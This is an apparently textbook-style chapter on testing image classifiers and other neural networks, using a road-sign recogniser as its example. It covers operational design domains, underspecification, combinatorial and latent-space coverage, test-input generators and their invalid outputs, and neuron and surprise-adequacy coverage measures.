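Recovery from a hardware failure happens about once per million operations, but the service depends on it. Williams gives such critical operations extra tests using an *acceleration factor*, the acceptable failure rate for the whole system divided by the acceptable rate for that operation. In the example this is 100 failures per million calls divided by 0.025, or 4,000. The number of tests is then

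500 × 0.000001 × 4,000 = 2.

Two passing tests show little more than that recovery can work. The tester can be 99% confident only that recovery fails less than 90% of the time. The factor divides up a fixed number of tests, so a tester who needs evidence of high reliability has to work out separately how many tests that takes.

The same method works for road signs. Suppose one photograph in 10,000 was taken at night and shows the sign that warns drivers they are entering a motorway in the wrong direction. A miniature of 200 photographs would contain 0.02 of these on average. If the company wants failures on them to be 500 times rarer than failures in general, it multiplies 0.02 by 500 and includes ten. The whole pool probably contains only about ten, so any further tests would require new photographs.

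When estimating the overall error rate, the tester should still give this group its true weight of one in 10,000. Musa and Ackerman sort failures into severity classes, and a separate result for each class is easier to interpret than a single score that includes severity. If a misread wrong-way sign counted as 1,000 ordinary errors, for example, these rare photographs would matter as much as a tenth of the pool, and the score would depend heavily on the choice of 1,000.

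An operational profile is harder to write for a classifier than for a telephone service. Engineers designed the telephone service's operations, so a tester can list them from the requirements and manuals. The road-sign classifier has only one operation, naming the sign, but the conditions in front of the camera vary. Its profile would have to list weather, light, dirt and damage, and there is no design document to show which of these affect the network.

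### Permitted conditions and partial requirements

Makers of automated vehicles list such conditions in an *operational design domain*. *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* (Sahu and Carlan, 2024) cites the engineering association SAE, which defines this domain as the conditions under which a driving system is designed to function. These include restrictions on environment, geography and time of day, and traffic or road features that must be present or absent. For the classifier, the domain might include German motorways by day and night, in rain but not in snow.

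This supplies boundaries, which a list of common uses does not. A photograph taken in snow would be outside the domain, so the company would not have to test whether the classifier reads it correctly, although it would have to ensure that the car does not rely on the classifier there. The domain usually leaves out how often each permitted condition occurs. It also covers only conditions that somebody thought to list. (Combining the listed conditions raises problems of its own.)

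The available data can influence the list. Sahu and Carlan wrote a basic domain for a stop-sign recogniser that covered all weather, lighting and sign sizes. They acknowledge that a real domain would include combinations involving the age and condition of the sign, but their dataset limited what they could examine. A tester who draws up the list from the labels in the pool will probably find that the pool covers the list well, but this is weak evidence that the pool covers the conditions found on the road.

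Some requirements for correct behaviour are also possible without a complete specification. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, use the term *contract* for an explicit statement of expected behaviour that a test could prove false. They describe three kinds of *stress test* for checking one:

- A stratified test compares results between groups, such as day and night photographs.
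- A shifted test measures average performance on data that differ from the training data in a chosen way, such as photographs from another camera.
- A contrastive test changes individual inputs and checks whether the output changes when it should not.

Such requirements can be based on human performance. If people still read a sign correctly after a certain amount of blur, the classifier should too. Testers can measure that amount in an experiment with volunteers, then automatically blur thousands of labelled photographs and check the classifier's outputs without further labelling. The requirement provides both new inputs and an oracle, but only for variations on photographs the testers already have. It does not cover kinds of sign missing from those photographs, or how often blur occurs. Some developers of language models publish much broader statements of intended behaviour, which are also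 incomplete.

### Models with equal scores

D'Amour and colleagues found that a good score on held-out data often does not guarantee good behaviour elsewhere, even for models from the same training process, which makes stress tests more important. They judge a model by its *risk*, its average penalty for wrong outputs on the population behind the training data. If every mistake counts the same, the risk is the error rate. A training process is *underspecified* if it could return many different models with nearly the same low risk. Held-out data from that population cannot distinguish between these models, so chance details of the training decide which one the developers get.

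A simple model of an epidemic shows how this can happen. Early in an outbreak, cases grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the rate at which an infected person infects others and D is the number of days they remain infectious. Early data are enough to estimate this growth rate, but not β and D separately. Cases grow by about 10% a day if β is 0.3 and D is 5, and also if β is 0.15 and D is 20. But about 6% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case, and about 30% in the second. D'Amour and colleagues give an example in which two such forecasts fit the early data equally well but predict peaks that differ by orders of magnitude.

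They then tried this with real data, building 1,000 models that predict the pressure inside the eye from genetic information. Many genetic variants nearly always occur together, so one can nearly substitute for another, and each model used a different selection of them. The models performed about equally well on British participants from the UK Biobank, a large health database. On participants classed as "non-British", performance varied far more, and a model's rank in the first group barely predicted its rank in the second (a correlation of 0.135, where 1 would mean the same order).

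Researchers trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier on the same data, changing only the random seed. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on held-out images, with a spread of 0.11 percentage points, but it was still substantially unclear how such models would perform when conditions changed. The researchers found signs of this problem, called underspecification, in every application they examined, including medical imaging, language and predictions from health records.

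They distinguish underspecification from a flaw in the data that affects every model. One skin-cancer classifier relied on the ink marks that doctors draw around suspicious spots. Because the marks did predict the label, retraining on the same images would probably produce another model that uses them. With underspecification, the retrained models differ from one another, so a road-sign tester could train the classifier several times and compare the versions on photographs from outside the pool. Large differences would mean that the held-out data do not determine how the classifier behaves on such photographs.

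Later work suggests that held-out scores are still informative when models differ more in quality. In 2021 John Miller and colleagues tested a wide range of models under several changes in conditions, and found that those with higher held-out accuracy usually did better in the new conditions. There were exceptions, including on a set of medical tissue images. The two findings are compatible, because D'Amour and colleagues deliberately compared models with almost identical scores, and a correlation tends to look weaker over such a narrow range. Held-out accuracy can help a company reject a poor classifier, but the company needs other evidence to choose between two that both score 96.2%.

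### What regulators require and what engineers can prove

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act requires the training, validation and testing data for high-risk systems to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. The data must also reflect the setting in which people will use the system. The Act does not define "sufficiently representative" or provide a way to measure it. The version adopted in 2024 applied these duties from August 2026 to high-risk uses such as recruitment, and from August 2027 to AI in certain regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing those dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028. Cars fall mainly under separate vehicle-approval rules, so Article 10 would not bind the road-sign company directly.

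The European Union Aviation Safety Agency separates two of the meanings in its 2024 guidance on machine learning. It defines data as complete if they cover the operational design domain, and as representative if their main characteristics are distributed much as they will be in use. A test set can easily have one property without the other, as the even split and the miniature do. For road vehicles, the international standard ISO 21448 requires datasets to be good approximations of the real world, but Sahu and Carlan say it gives no practical guidance on how to collect them.

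Delseny and colleagues wrote their white paper to identify obstacles to certifying machine-learning systems. They leave three questions about representativeness open: how to prove that a dataset represents the operational design domain, how to quantify representativeness, especially for text and images, and which of the training, validation and test datasets must be representative.

On the first question, they state that nobody can demonstrate that a sample represents a population without knowing how the population is distributed. This is right for a miniature, since there is nothing to compare the miniature with, but too strong for random selection, where the evidence comes from the procedure. Even with random selection, the tester can prove only that the 200 represent the pool, and has to argue separately that the pool represents the road.

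It is easiest to quantify how well a sample matches the inputs it must represent when a few known factors account for most of the variation. Delseny and colleagues give the example of nearly 90,000 mammograms, which all show the same part of the body and were taken under controlled conditions. The images differ mainly because of factors such as age, body size and the presence of cancer, so a tester can sample within groups defined by these factors. They consider a similar approach futile for recognising objects in video unless the developers severely restrict the conditions of use. In image analysis generally, they say, nobody can guarantee in advance that a sample is representative, but testers can detect some samples that are not. A road-sign tester could do this by looking for new photographs that resemble nothing in the pool.

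The third question divided the white paper's working group. Some members would require only the test data to be representative, an idea the paper calls "still very controversial". It makes sense for estimating an error rate, because a representative test set gives a fair estimate however the developers trained the model. The objection is that without an earlier check on its training photographs, a company might not discover that they were inadequate until the final test, when correcting them is expensive.

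## Dividing the input space and filling its gaps

A company can assess its photographs long before the final test by listing the conditions it expects on the road and checking which combinations the photographs show. Engineers developed this approach, *combinatorial testing*, for ordinary software with many settings. It needs only the inputs and a list of conditions, so testers can use it without access to the inside of the model.

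### Combining conditions

Suppose the road-sign tester settles on six conditions, or *factors*, and gives each of them four values.

| Factor | Values |
|---|---|
| Light | daylight, low sun, dusk, night |
| Weather | dry, light rain, heavy rain, dense fog |
| Sign surface | clean, dirty, faded, stickers |
| Hidden part of the sign | none, up to a quarter, up to half, more than half |
| Distance | under 20 m, 20–40 m, 40–80 m, over 80 m |
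| Camera lens | clean, dusty, wet, scratched |

Testers often draw such a list as a *classification tree*, with a branch for each factor that splits into its values. Every photograph has to fit exactly one value of each factor, so the tester must decide where a sign that is both dirty and faded belongs. Testers leave out impossible combinations, such as a visible sign 90 metres away in fog that hides everything beyond 50 metres.

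If we ignore such exclusions, the six factors make 4⁶ = 4,096 combinations, about 20 times the labelling budget of 200. Testers therefore often settle for covering every *pair* of values, such as night with a wet lens. There are 15 ways to choose two of the six factors, and each choice gives 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of values, for 240 in all. Each photograph shows 15 of these pairs, so covering all 240 takes at least 16 photographs.

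Sixteen photographs are not quite enough to cover every pair of values. If they did, no pair could appear twice, and each value would appear in exactly four photographs. Any one photograph would then share its light with three others, its weather with three different ones, and so on through the six factors. That requires 18 other photographs, and there are only 15. The tester needs a few more than 16, but still far fewer than 200. Covering all 1,280 combinations of three values takes at least 64 photographs.

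The usual reason for testing only small combinations is that interactions between a few parameters cause most software failures (*Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage*, 2023). That finding comes from conventional programs, where a faulty combination of settings will often fail every time. If a classifier misreads 30% of photographs taken at night in heavy rain, a single such photograph has a 70% chance of missing the problem. If the tester spreads all 200 photographs evenly over the values, each pair appears in about 12 of them, and the chance that the classifier reads all 12 correctly falls to about 1%. As with the even split of day and night, the tester would have to weight the results to estimate the error rate on the road.

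### Measuring which combinations are missing

To count combinations, the tester has to know the conditions in every photograph. A vision-language model, which scores how well an image matches a written description, can identify some of them. Hashemi, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Coverage in AI Test & Evaluation through Generative Augmentation*, compared each image with descriptions of a day scene and a night scene and kept the better match. They tested this on wildlife-camera images and driving images, with 100 night images in each set. Precision and recall were both 95% on the first set and 98% on the second, so the model found nearly all the night images and labeled few others as night. It was less accurate for rain and snow, which change an image less.

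*Combinatorial coverage* is the share of all valid combinations that a dataset contains. For combinations of t values,

coverage(D) = |Dₜ| / |Uₜ|,

where Dₜ is the set of combinations in the dataset and Uₜ is the set of all valid ones. If the 200 test photographs contain 180 of the 240 pairs, their coverage is 75%.

A related measure compares two datasets with each other. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, use *set difference combinatorial coverage*, the share of one dataset's combinations that the other lacks:

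difference(A, B) = |Aₜ \ Bₜ| / |Aₜ|,

where Aₜ \ Bₜ contains the combinations in A but not in B. Suppose photographs from cars in use contain 200 pairs, and the test set has 170 of these plus 10 others. The test set lacks 30 of the 200 pairs from use, or 15%. In the other direction, 10 of its 180 pairs, or 6%, have not occurred in use. The same formula can compare test data with training data, to check whether the test includes anything unfamiliar to the model.

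Cody and colleagues tried the measure on handwritten digits, training a classifier on 9,000 upright images and testing it on copies rotated by 15 to 90 degrees. Their factors were the digit, whether it contains a closed loop, how dense the ink is, and a region on a map made by an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and reconstructs the image from them. They called a rotated image covered if every pair of its factor values also occurred in the upright images.

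| Rotation | Accuracy overall | Accuracy on covered images | Accuracy on uncovered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 95% | 96% | 81% |
| 45° | 44% | 49% | 18% |
| 90° | 17% | 21% | 9% |

Uncovered images were harder to classify at every angle, so the method is useful for finding failures, but it is much less useful for showing that an image is safe. At 90 degrees, 68% of the images counted as covered, and the classifier got 79% of those wrong. A tester would naturally check the share of the rotated images' pairs that were missing from the training data, but that share stayed between 5% and 10% while accuracy fell from 95% to 17%. The reverse figure, the share of training pairs missing from the rotated images, rose steadily from 4% to 28% as accuracy fell.

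That relationship depended on the autoencoder regions. Without them, Cody and colleagues found no correlation between coverage and error, because rotating a digit hardly changes its ink or loops. The usefulness of a high coverage figure therefore depends on which factors were chosen.

The measure also ignores how often each combination occurs. In another experiment, Cody and colleagues compared a classifier trained on images at one angle with a classifier trained on images at three. On images at 30, 45 and 60 degrees, the shares of missing pairs were similar, 7.8% and 7.0%, but 1,337 images contained a missing pair for the first classifier and 232 for the second. A tester should count the affected images as well as the missing pairs.

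### Finding conditions that nobody listed

People who look through a sample of inputs may notice factors that are not on the list. In *DeepHyperion*, Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues (2021) built a testing tool around this idea. Three of them tagged handwritten digits and agreed on four features: boldness, smoothness, discontinuity and rotation. They then looked for a formula to measure each feature and compared its results with the human ratings. The formula for discontinuity had a correlation of 0.90 with the ratings. The best formula for smoothness had a correlation of only 0.05, so they dropped that feature, although their experiment did not show that it was unimportant to the classifier.

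DeepHyperion produces a *feature map*, a grid with one feature along each side. It picks an image from a random filled cell, slightly bends the curves that make up the digit, and measures the new image to find its cell. It keeps the new image if that cell is empty or if the image is closer to being misclassified than the one already there. In one hour, starting from images of the digit 5, a map of rotation and boldness yielded about 7,300 misclassified images, while two rival tools found 111 and 43. For every pair of features, failures appeared in more than 100 different cells.

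The maps also show where failures are concentrated. For example, thin digits that lean left nearly always failed. The tool made these images by repeatedly altering its most failure-prone examples, so the failure rates don't estimate how often a thin, left-leaning 5 fails in ordinary handwriting.

Zohdinasab and colleagues also tested a self-driving system on simulated roads. Failure was very likely in a clear region of the map based on the car's behaviour (its average position in the lane and how much its steering varied), but in no region of the map based on the number of turns and the sharpest bend. Testers can measure the car's behaviour only by having it drive the road, so they cannot use it to choose roads in advance.

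*Exposing and Explaining Misbehaviours of Deep Learning Systems* (Zohdinasab, 2024) reduced this difficulty with DeepAtash-LR, which targets a chosen cell of the map and uses a linear model to predict the behaviour before running the simulation. It generated an average of 3.6 failing roads per run in the target cells, compared with 0.06 for an improved version of DeepHyperion. Another successor, DeepTheia, takes its features from a neural network's internal layers, so no expert has to define them. People found the images within its cells fairly similar. But explanations of failures can still be hard to use. In a comparison of feature maps with two other kinds of explanation, software experts found none of the three useful in 28% of cases.

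A generative model can supply factors too. A *variational autoencoder* learns to turn an image into a list of numbers, called its *latent* representation, and back into an image. The tester can treat each number as a factor, divide its range into intervals and count combinations as before. Research groups led by Taejoon Byun and Swaroopa Dola have proposed such coverage measures. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) used 400 latent numbers for small images of digits. Dividing each number's range into four intervals would give about 1.28 million pairs of intervals to count.

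One image covers 79,800 of those pairs, so the number of tests may still be manageable. The larger problem is that a photographer cannot work out what to look for from a missing pair, such as a high 17th number with a low 203rd. The tester can only use the generative model to produce an example. The model also learned its numbers from existing photographs, so if none of them shows snow, full coverage of the latent space would probably not include snow.

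Recent tools can name newly found factors. *SeFaR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026) starts with trees of features in which some branches have an open slot for values that nobody has listed. An image-editing model changes one feature at a time, such as the colour of the vehicle ahead, and a vision-language model describes how each edited image that causes a failure differs from the original. The tool groups similar descriptions and tests the most common ones in the next round. One driving model was not supposed to accelerate when another vehicle was within 10 metres in its lane. It failed consistently when that vehicle was blue, green or teal, and teal was not on the original list.

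The second round matters because the first identifies only features that failing images share. If the editing model often paints cars teal, teal would be common among failures even if it did not cause them. The second round is a fairer test because it edits the original images to make the cars teal and then counts the failures.

A tester who searches labelled photographs for groups with high error rates faces a similar risk. Suppose the classifier misreads 3.8% of photographs whatever the conditions, and the tester spreads 200 labels evenly over the six factors. Each of the 240 pairs then appears in about 12 photographs, and about two of the pairs would show at least three errors by chance, an apparent error rate of 25% or more. The tester should label new photographs from such a group before acting on it.

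### Filling a missing combination

The simplest way to fill a gap is to collect real photographs of the missing combination, but rare conditions can take months to appear. Testers can also transform an existing input, build a scene in a simulator or use a generative model. In each case they need to know the correct output for the new input.

Zhu and colleagues tested face recognition by editing photographs to add glasses or make-up or to change hairstyles. They specified when each transformation applies. For example, automated passport control requires people to remove anything that obscures the face, so adding glasses would produce an irrelevant test.

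The correct output may follow from a *metamorphic relation*, a rule about how the outputs for related inputs should compare. If T darkens a photograph slightly and f(x) is the classifier's answer for photograph x, the rule is

f(T(x)) = f(x).

Some relations require the answer to change in a known way. For example, mirroring a sign that says "turn left" should change the answer to "turn right". If a pair of answers breaks the rule, at least one of them is wrong. Metamorphic tests can therefore find errors without labels, so the tester can run them on all 100,000 photographs in the pool. However, a classifier that reads a stop sign as a speed limit sign in both versions of a photograph still passes a test that requires the answers to match, so the share of pairs that pass does not measure accuracy.

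Written requirements can be used both to divide the input space and to fill its gaps. *RBT4DNN* (Dwyer, 2025) splits a requirement into a condition, which is used to prompt an image generator, and a consequence, which serves as the test oracle. If the rule is not to accelerate when a vehicle is close ahead, the generator would produce images with a vehicle close ahead, and any acceleration would count as a failure. Testers can avoid labelling each image only if the generator follows its prompt.

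A simulator can supply the correct answer for each test input because its program specifies what the scene contains. Mozumder and colleagues point out that simulators can vary only what their parameters allow, and that failures in use often come from variations in weather, light or terrain that simulators do not capture. Generative models can produce more varied and realistic inputs but give less control over the content.

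Hashemi and colleagues tested whether generated images could replace missing real ones. They compared two models that decide whether a wildlife-camera image contains an animal. One model's training data contained only day images, while the other's contained both day and night images. The test set had 864 day images but only 100 night images, so they used an image-editing model to turn day images into night ones. The table shows F1 scores, which fall when a model misses animals or raises false alarms and reach 1 for a perfect model.

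| Test set | Trained on day only | Trained on day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with few night images | 0.705 | 0.694 |
| With generated night images added | 0.591 | 0.642 |
| With more real night images | 0.603 | 0.645 |

The ranking reversed with the generated images, as it did with the real ones. The same reversal occurred in a test of object detection on driving images, although both scores there were about 0.025 lower with generated images than with real ones.

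The method has a serious practical limit. Hashemi and colleagues trained the image editor on real day and night images from the same collections, which a company with no night photographs would not have. The original test set also contained 100 real night images. The two models scored 0.073 and 0.445 on real night images, so a separate night score would probably have revealed the difference without any generated images. Generation would be more valuable for a condition with almost no real examples, but the generated images would also be hardest to check in that case.

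A statistical check measured how close the generated images were to real night images in the tested model's internal representation. With an editor trained on the wrong collection, the statistics got much worse, but the comparison of the driving models hardly changed. Good statistics also did not guarantee that the images were useful for object detection, because the measure can miss the loss of small details.

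Sahu and Carlan instead look for new test data that lower the measured performance, because a good test in their approach reveals defects. This suits finding failures but not estimating performance.

### Generated images that are invalid or mislabelled

According to *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators* (2025), most generators start with a labelled image and assume that small changes preserve its label. Riccio and Tonella tested that assumption with 220 human assessors in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022). They define an input as valid if a person can confidently give it one of the task's labels, so a picture of a car is not a valid input for an animal classifier.

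Riccio and Tonella ran five generators on handwritten digits, house numbers and larger photographs, starting from images of the digit 5 or of pizza. Every generated image had caused an apparent failure, in which the classifier's answer differed from the starting label. Two people then looked at each image, and Riccio and Tonella discarded those on which the two disagreed about validity. People recognised about 96% of the remaining handwritten digits as digits, and about 81% of the house numbers as house numbers. On average, only 38% of the valid house numbers still showed the original digit.

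A generator called Sinvad, for example, produced 100 house-number images that the classifier had apparently misread. The two assessors agreed about the validity of 74 and accepted 67 as house numbers, but only about six of those still showed the original digit, a 5. In one of the other images, the digit had become a 1. A tester who trusted the original labels would have reported 100 errors with good evidence for only about six.

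The search makes this problem worse because it changes an image until the classifier no longer outputs "5", and the search can do this by turning the 5 into another digit. The more accurately the classifier recognizes the new digit, the more likely the tool is to report a false failure.

Automatic validity checks help only partly. The two that Riccio and Tonella tried matched human judgements 78% of the time. They rejected at least 99% of the house numbers from a generator that draws digits in black and white, although people recognised 61% of them. These checks compare an image with the training data, so they can reject the unfamiliar but legitimate inputs that a tester wants. They also do not check whether the label has changed.

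Maryam and colleagues repeated this kind of study with 364 assessors and included diffusion models, which generate an image by gradually removing noise. The results below are for their diffusion-based generator with larger changes to the image.

| Task | Apparent failures | Valid according to both people | Valid and still showing the original class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 87 | 35 | 12 |
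| House numbers | 95 | 22 | 4 |
| Small photographs in ten classes | 87 | 54 | 37 |
| Teddy bears | 87 | 82 | 46 |
| Pizzas | 73 | 73 | 63 |

Diffusion did better than older generators on the small photographs, where the other two types produced only four and five usable failures. On digits and house numbers it did worse than a *generative adversarial network*, which is trained against a second network that detects fakes. At these rates, a tester who wants ten genuine failures would have to check about 12 pizza images or nearly 240 house numbers. As with house numbers, a small change to a road sign can turn one number into another, such as a 30 into an 80.

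Newer generators give the tester more control. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) presents a method that adjusts a diffusion model separately for each test until the output causes a chosen failure. The method found 20% to 100% more relevant failures than existing methods in a similar running time. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) describes a method that uses another type of generator to change individual image features and looks for irrelevant ones that affect the model's output. More control should reduce accidental label changes, but a method that adjusts an image until the classifier fails can still produce an apparent failure by changing the image's correct label. Testers therefore need to reserve part of the labelling budget to check a random sample of the generated images.

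### Signs of a bad division

A cell's error rate is an average and can combine groups with very different error rates. Suppose a fifth of the night photographs show wet signs, and the classifier misreads 60% of the wet signs but only 10% of the dry ones. The night error rate is 20%, as before. In a rainier month, when two-fifths of the signs are wet, it rises to 30%, so the old figure is wrong even though the classifier has not changed.

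To detect this, the tester can split a cell's results by a further condition and check whether the error rates differ by more than chance would explain. In a sample with the same proportions as the pool, the 20 night photographs would contain about four wet signs, too few for this comparison. With 100 night photographs, the tester could expect 12 errors among 20 wet signs and 8 among 80 dry ones, a difference large enough to justify a separate cell.

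Failures in use that fit no cell are a sign that a factor or value is missing. If drivers report that the classifier misreads flickering electronic signs, and the list of sign surfaces has only painted ones, the tester needs to add a value. Giving every factor the extra value "other", much like the open slot in SeFaR's trees, helps testers avoid forcing unfamiliar cases into familiar cells. A growing share of photographs under "other" is a warning even before anyone reports a failure.

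Some cells of the input space never occur in use, and trying to fill them can waste labeling effort on impossible scenes. Sahu and Carlan describe a coverage tool that can suggest missing combinations, such as sunshine with snow and a rainbow. They recommend filtering its suggestions by how likely they are in real life and how hard they would be to obtain.

A combination may still occur in use even if its cell in the pool is empty. If none of 100,000 randomly collected photographs shows it, the tester can be 99% confident only that it occurs in fewer than about 46 photographs per million. A large fleet could still encounter it every day, so if a mistake there would be dangerous, the tester should create the scene and test it.

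## Choosing inputs by the model's internal activity

A coverage figure based on a list of conditions cannot account for a condition that nobody listed. Researchers have therefore also looked for gaps in coverage by recording which parts of the network respond to the test inputs. This requires access to the network but no labels. The road-sign tester could run the classifier on all 100,000 photographs, record its internal activity, and use the 200 labels on photographs that produce new kinds of activity.

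The idea comes from *code coverage*, the share of a program's statements or branches that a test set runs. Tests cannot expose a mistake in a statement they never run, so low coverage is a clear warning. High coverage is weaker evidence that the tests are effective. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, mention a study of Java programs in which coverage had only a low to moderate correlation with the effectiveness of test sets of the same size.

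### From statements to neurons

Kexin Pei and colleagues proposed a version for neural networks in *DeepXplore* (2017). A neuron multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight and adds up the results. In many networks it then replaces a negative sum with zero. *Neuron coverage* is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold t for at least one input in the test set T:

NC(T) = (number of neurons with output above t for some x in T) / (number of neurons).

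Sun, Huang and Kroening (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, give the weights of a network small enough to work out by hand. It takes two numbers, x and y, and has two hidden layers of three neurons each:

A = 4x + y, B = −2y, C = y − x

D = 2A − 7B + C, E = 3A + 6B − 5C, F = −A + 4B + 9C

Any negative result becomes 0 before the next layer uses it.

| Input (x, y) | A | B | C | D | E | F |
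|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 8 |
| (0, −1) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| (1, −0.1) | 3.9 | 0.2 | 0 | 6.4 | 12.9 | 0 |

With a threshold of 0, the input (0, 1) covers A, C, D and F, or four of the six neurons (67%). Adding (0, −1) covers B and E, so two inputs are enough for 100% coverage. Testing these two inputs reveals very little about what the network does with other pairs of numbers.

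The comparison with code fails because an "inactive" neuron can still affect the result, whereas a statement that does not run cannot. For the input (1, −0.1), neuron B outputs 0.2. With a threshold of 0.25 it counts as inactive, yet it lowers D from 7.8 to 6.4. Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021) raise this objection in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* and add that the neurons in a layer work together, so a single neuron, unlike a statement, is not a separate unit of computation. Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022) point out in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* that nearly every test exercises nearly every neuron, and that the network's behaviour changes because the values change. Activating a neuron once is therefore much weaker evidence of testing than running a statement once.

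The coverage figure also depends heavily on the threshold. Usman and colleagues ran a small digit classifier on the 10,000 test images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The images covered all of its neurons at a threshold of 0, 62% at 0.2 and 24% at 0.75. In another experiment, 25 random MNIST images reached full coverage because the experimenters gave inactive neurons random values between 0 and 0.1, as Mani, Tamilselvam and colleagues (2019) explain in *Coverage Testing of Deep Learning Models using Dataset Characterization*. Critics often cite this result as proof that the measure is too easy to satisfy, but it depended on those random values. In *DeepXplore*, with a threshold of 0.75, ten random inputs covered less than 34% of neurons, and the whole MNIST test set covered between 58% and 84%, depending on the network. Coverage is therefore little help in choosing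 200 images when the threshold is so low that a handful cover every neuron, or so high that 10,000 do not.

Much of the variation in neuron activity also follows the classifier's answers. *NCCR* (2025) shows the output of every neuron in three classifiers of digit images for 1,000 images, 100 of each digit. Images of the same digit produced very similar activity, so a tester could probably raise coverage just by including every digit. In *DeepTest* (2017), Yuchi Tian and colleagues found that neuron coverage in driving models varied with the steering angle and differed between left and right turns. They took this as evidence that coverage approximates the diversity of inputs and outputs well, which may be true, but a tester can read the steering angle directly from the output.

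### Ranges, pairs and patterns

In 2018 Lei Ma and colleagues proposed finer measures based on the range of each neuron's outputs on the training data. *K-multisection coverage* divides each neuron's range into k equal sections and measures the share of these sections that the test inputs reach. Suppose k is 3 and the outputs of D, E and F each ranged from 0 to 15 in training. The inputs (0, 1) and (0, −1) produce 3 and 0 for D, 0 and 12 for E, and 8 and 8 for F. They reach one section for D, two for E and one for F, so coverage is four out of nine, or 44%, compared with 100% for plain neuron coverage. *Strong activation coverage* is the share of neurons that at least one test input pushes above their training maximum. E would count if it output 20, for example.

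Sun and colleagues adapted a rule from aviation software, which requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. In their *sign-sign coverage*, two inputs cover a pair of neurons in neighbouring layers if

- the earlier neuron is on for one input and off for the other,
- no other neuron in its layer switches on or off, and
- the later neuron also switches.

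Changing the input from (0, −1) to (1, −0.1) switches A on and leaves B on and C off. It also switches D on and F off, so these two inputs cover two of the nine pairs between the hidden layers, A–D and A–F.

The nearest equivalent of a path through a program is the complete pattern of neurons that are on and off. All inputs with the same pattern go through the same linear calculation, so grouping inputs by pattern resembles the way testers derive equivalence classes from source code. However, n neurons can have up to 2ⁿ patterns, which is 64 for the small network and an astronomical number for a real one. Sun and colleagues consider testing every pattern computationally intractable. The classes would not be homogeneous either, because a single linear calculation can give different labels to different inputs.

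### Comparing an input with the training data

In 2019, Jinhan Kim, Robert Feldt and Shin Yoo proposed *surprise adequacy*, which scores how unusual the model's activity for an input is compared with its activity for the training data. The outputs of the neurons in one chosen layer form a list of numbers a(x), which gives the position of input x in a space with one dimension per neuron.

The likelihood-based score is

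LSA(x) = −log f(a(x)),

where f is the estimated density of training examples at that position, using only examples from the class that the network predicts for x. The score is high where there are few such examples nearby.

The distance-based score is a ratio:

DSA(x) = distance(a(x), a(x₁)) / distance(a(x₁), a(x₂)).

Here x₁ is the nearest training example of the predicted class, and x₂ is the training example from any other class nearest to x₁. Suppose the classifier reads a new photograph as a stop sign. If its activity is 6 units from that of the nearest training stop sign, which is 4 units from the nearest training example of another sign, the score is 6/4 = 1.5. A score above 1 means that the photograph is further from the nearest stop sign than that stop sign is from a different sign, which is a reason to check the photograph.

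These scores apply to individual inputs, so a tester can label the photographs with the highest surprise scores. In the comparison of 15 ways of choosing inputs, doing this with the distance-based score worked well for finding failures but badly for estimating accuracy. Testers can also use such scores to guide a random sample. *Surprise coverage* measures a whole test set by dividing the range of scores into sections and counting how many the set reaches. The tester has to set an upper limit for the range because some inputs with very high scores are irrelevant, such as a picture of an apple given to a road-sign classifier.

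### Whether coverage goes with failures

Early papers supported coverage measures by adding adversarial images to a test set and showing that coverage rose. Chen and colleagues found that this is weak evidence, because adding ordinary images can raise coverage just as much. In their trial, 5,000 small photographs gave a k-multisection coverage of 58.5%. Adding 5,000 adversarial images raised it to 63.8%, while adding 5,000 ordinary photographs instead raised it to 64.5%.

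They then compared test sets of equal size, using nine combinations of network and dataset. Most of the sets mixed ordinary and adversarial inputs in random proportions, and others had only ordinary inputs. They measured failures both as the share of inputs that were adversarial, whether or not the attack had worked, and as the share that the network got wrong. The table shows how coverage correlated with the share of wrong answers in sets of 1,000 inputs, for two of the networks and one widely used attack.

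| Coverage measure | Digits, mixed sets | Digits, ordinary only | Small photographs, mixed sets | Small photographs, ordinary only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | −0.10 | −0.07 | −0.25 | 0.01 |
| K-multisection | 0.27 | 0.07 | −0.49 | 0.03 |
| Strong activation | 0.38 | 0.02 | 0.14 | −0.03 |
| Likelihood-based surprise | 0.91 | 0.12 | 0.68 | −0.05 |

Only likelihood-based surprise coverage did well on mixed sets. It correlated at least moderately with the share of adversarial inputs for five of the nine combinations, but not for either network trained on ImageNet, a large and varied collection of photographs. K-multisection coverage had a negative correlation in 45% of cases and a moderate or stronger positive one in only 3%.

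On ordinary inputs alone, no measure had even a moderate positive correlation with wrong answers for any of the networks. Part of the reason is that the experiment used random sets drawn from one collection, which have similar error rates and so leave little for a coverage measure to predict. The road-sign classifier, for example, would make between 26 and 50 errors on most random sets of 1,000 photographs. Zenan Li and colleagues avoided this problem in 2019 by comparing equal-sized sets of ordinary images with different error rates. The coverage measures available at the time still did not distinguish the sets, according to *NPC* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2022). This result is probably the most relevant one for the road-sign tester, whose main concern is ordinary photographs.

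The good results for surprise coverage also depended on the upper limit set for the scores. When Chen and colleagues lowered this limit to leave out the highest tenth of the scores, the correlation with adversarial inputs fell from 0.91 to −0.21 for the digits and from 0.68 to −0.86 for the small photographs. They found no guidance on where to set the limit.

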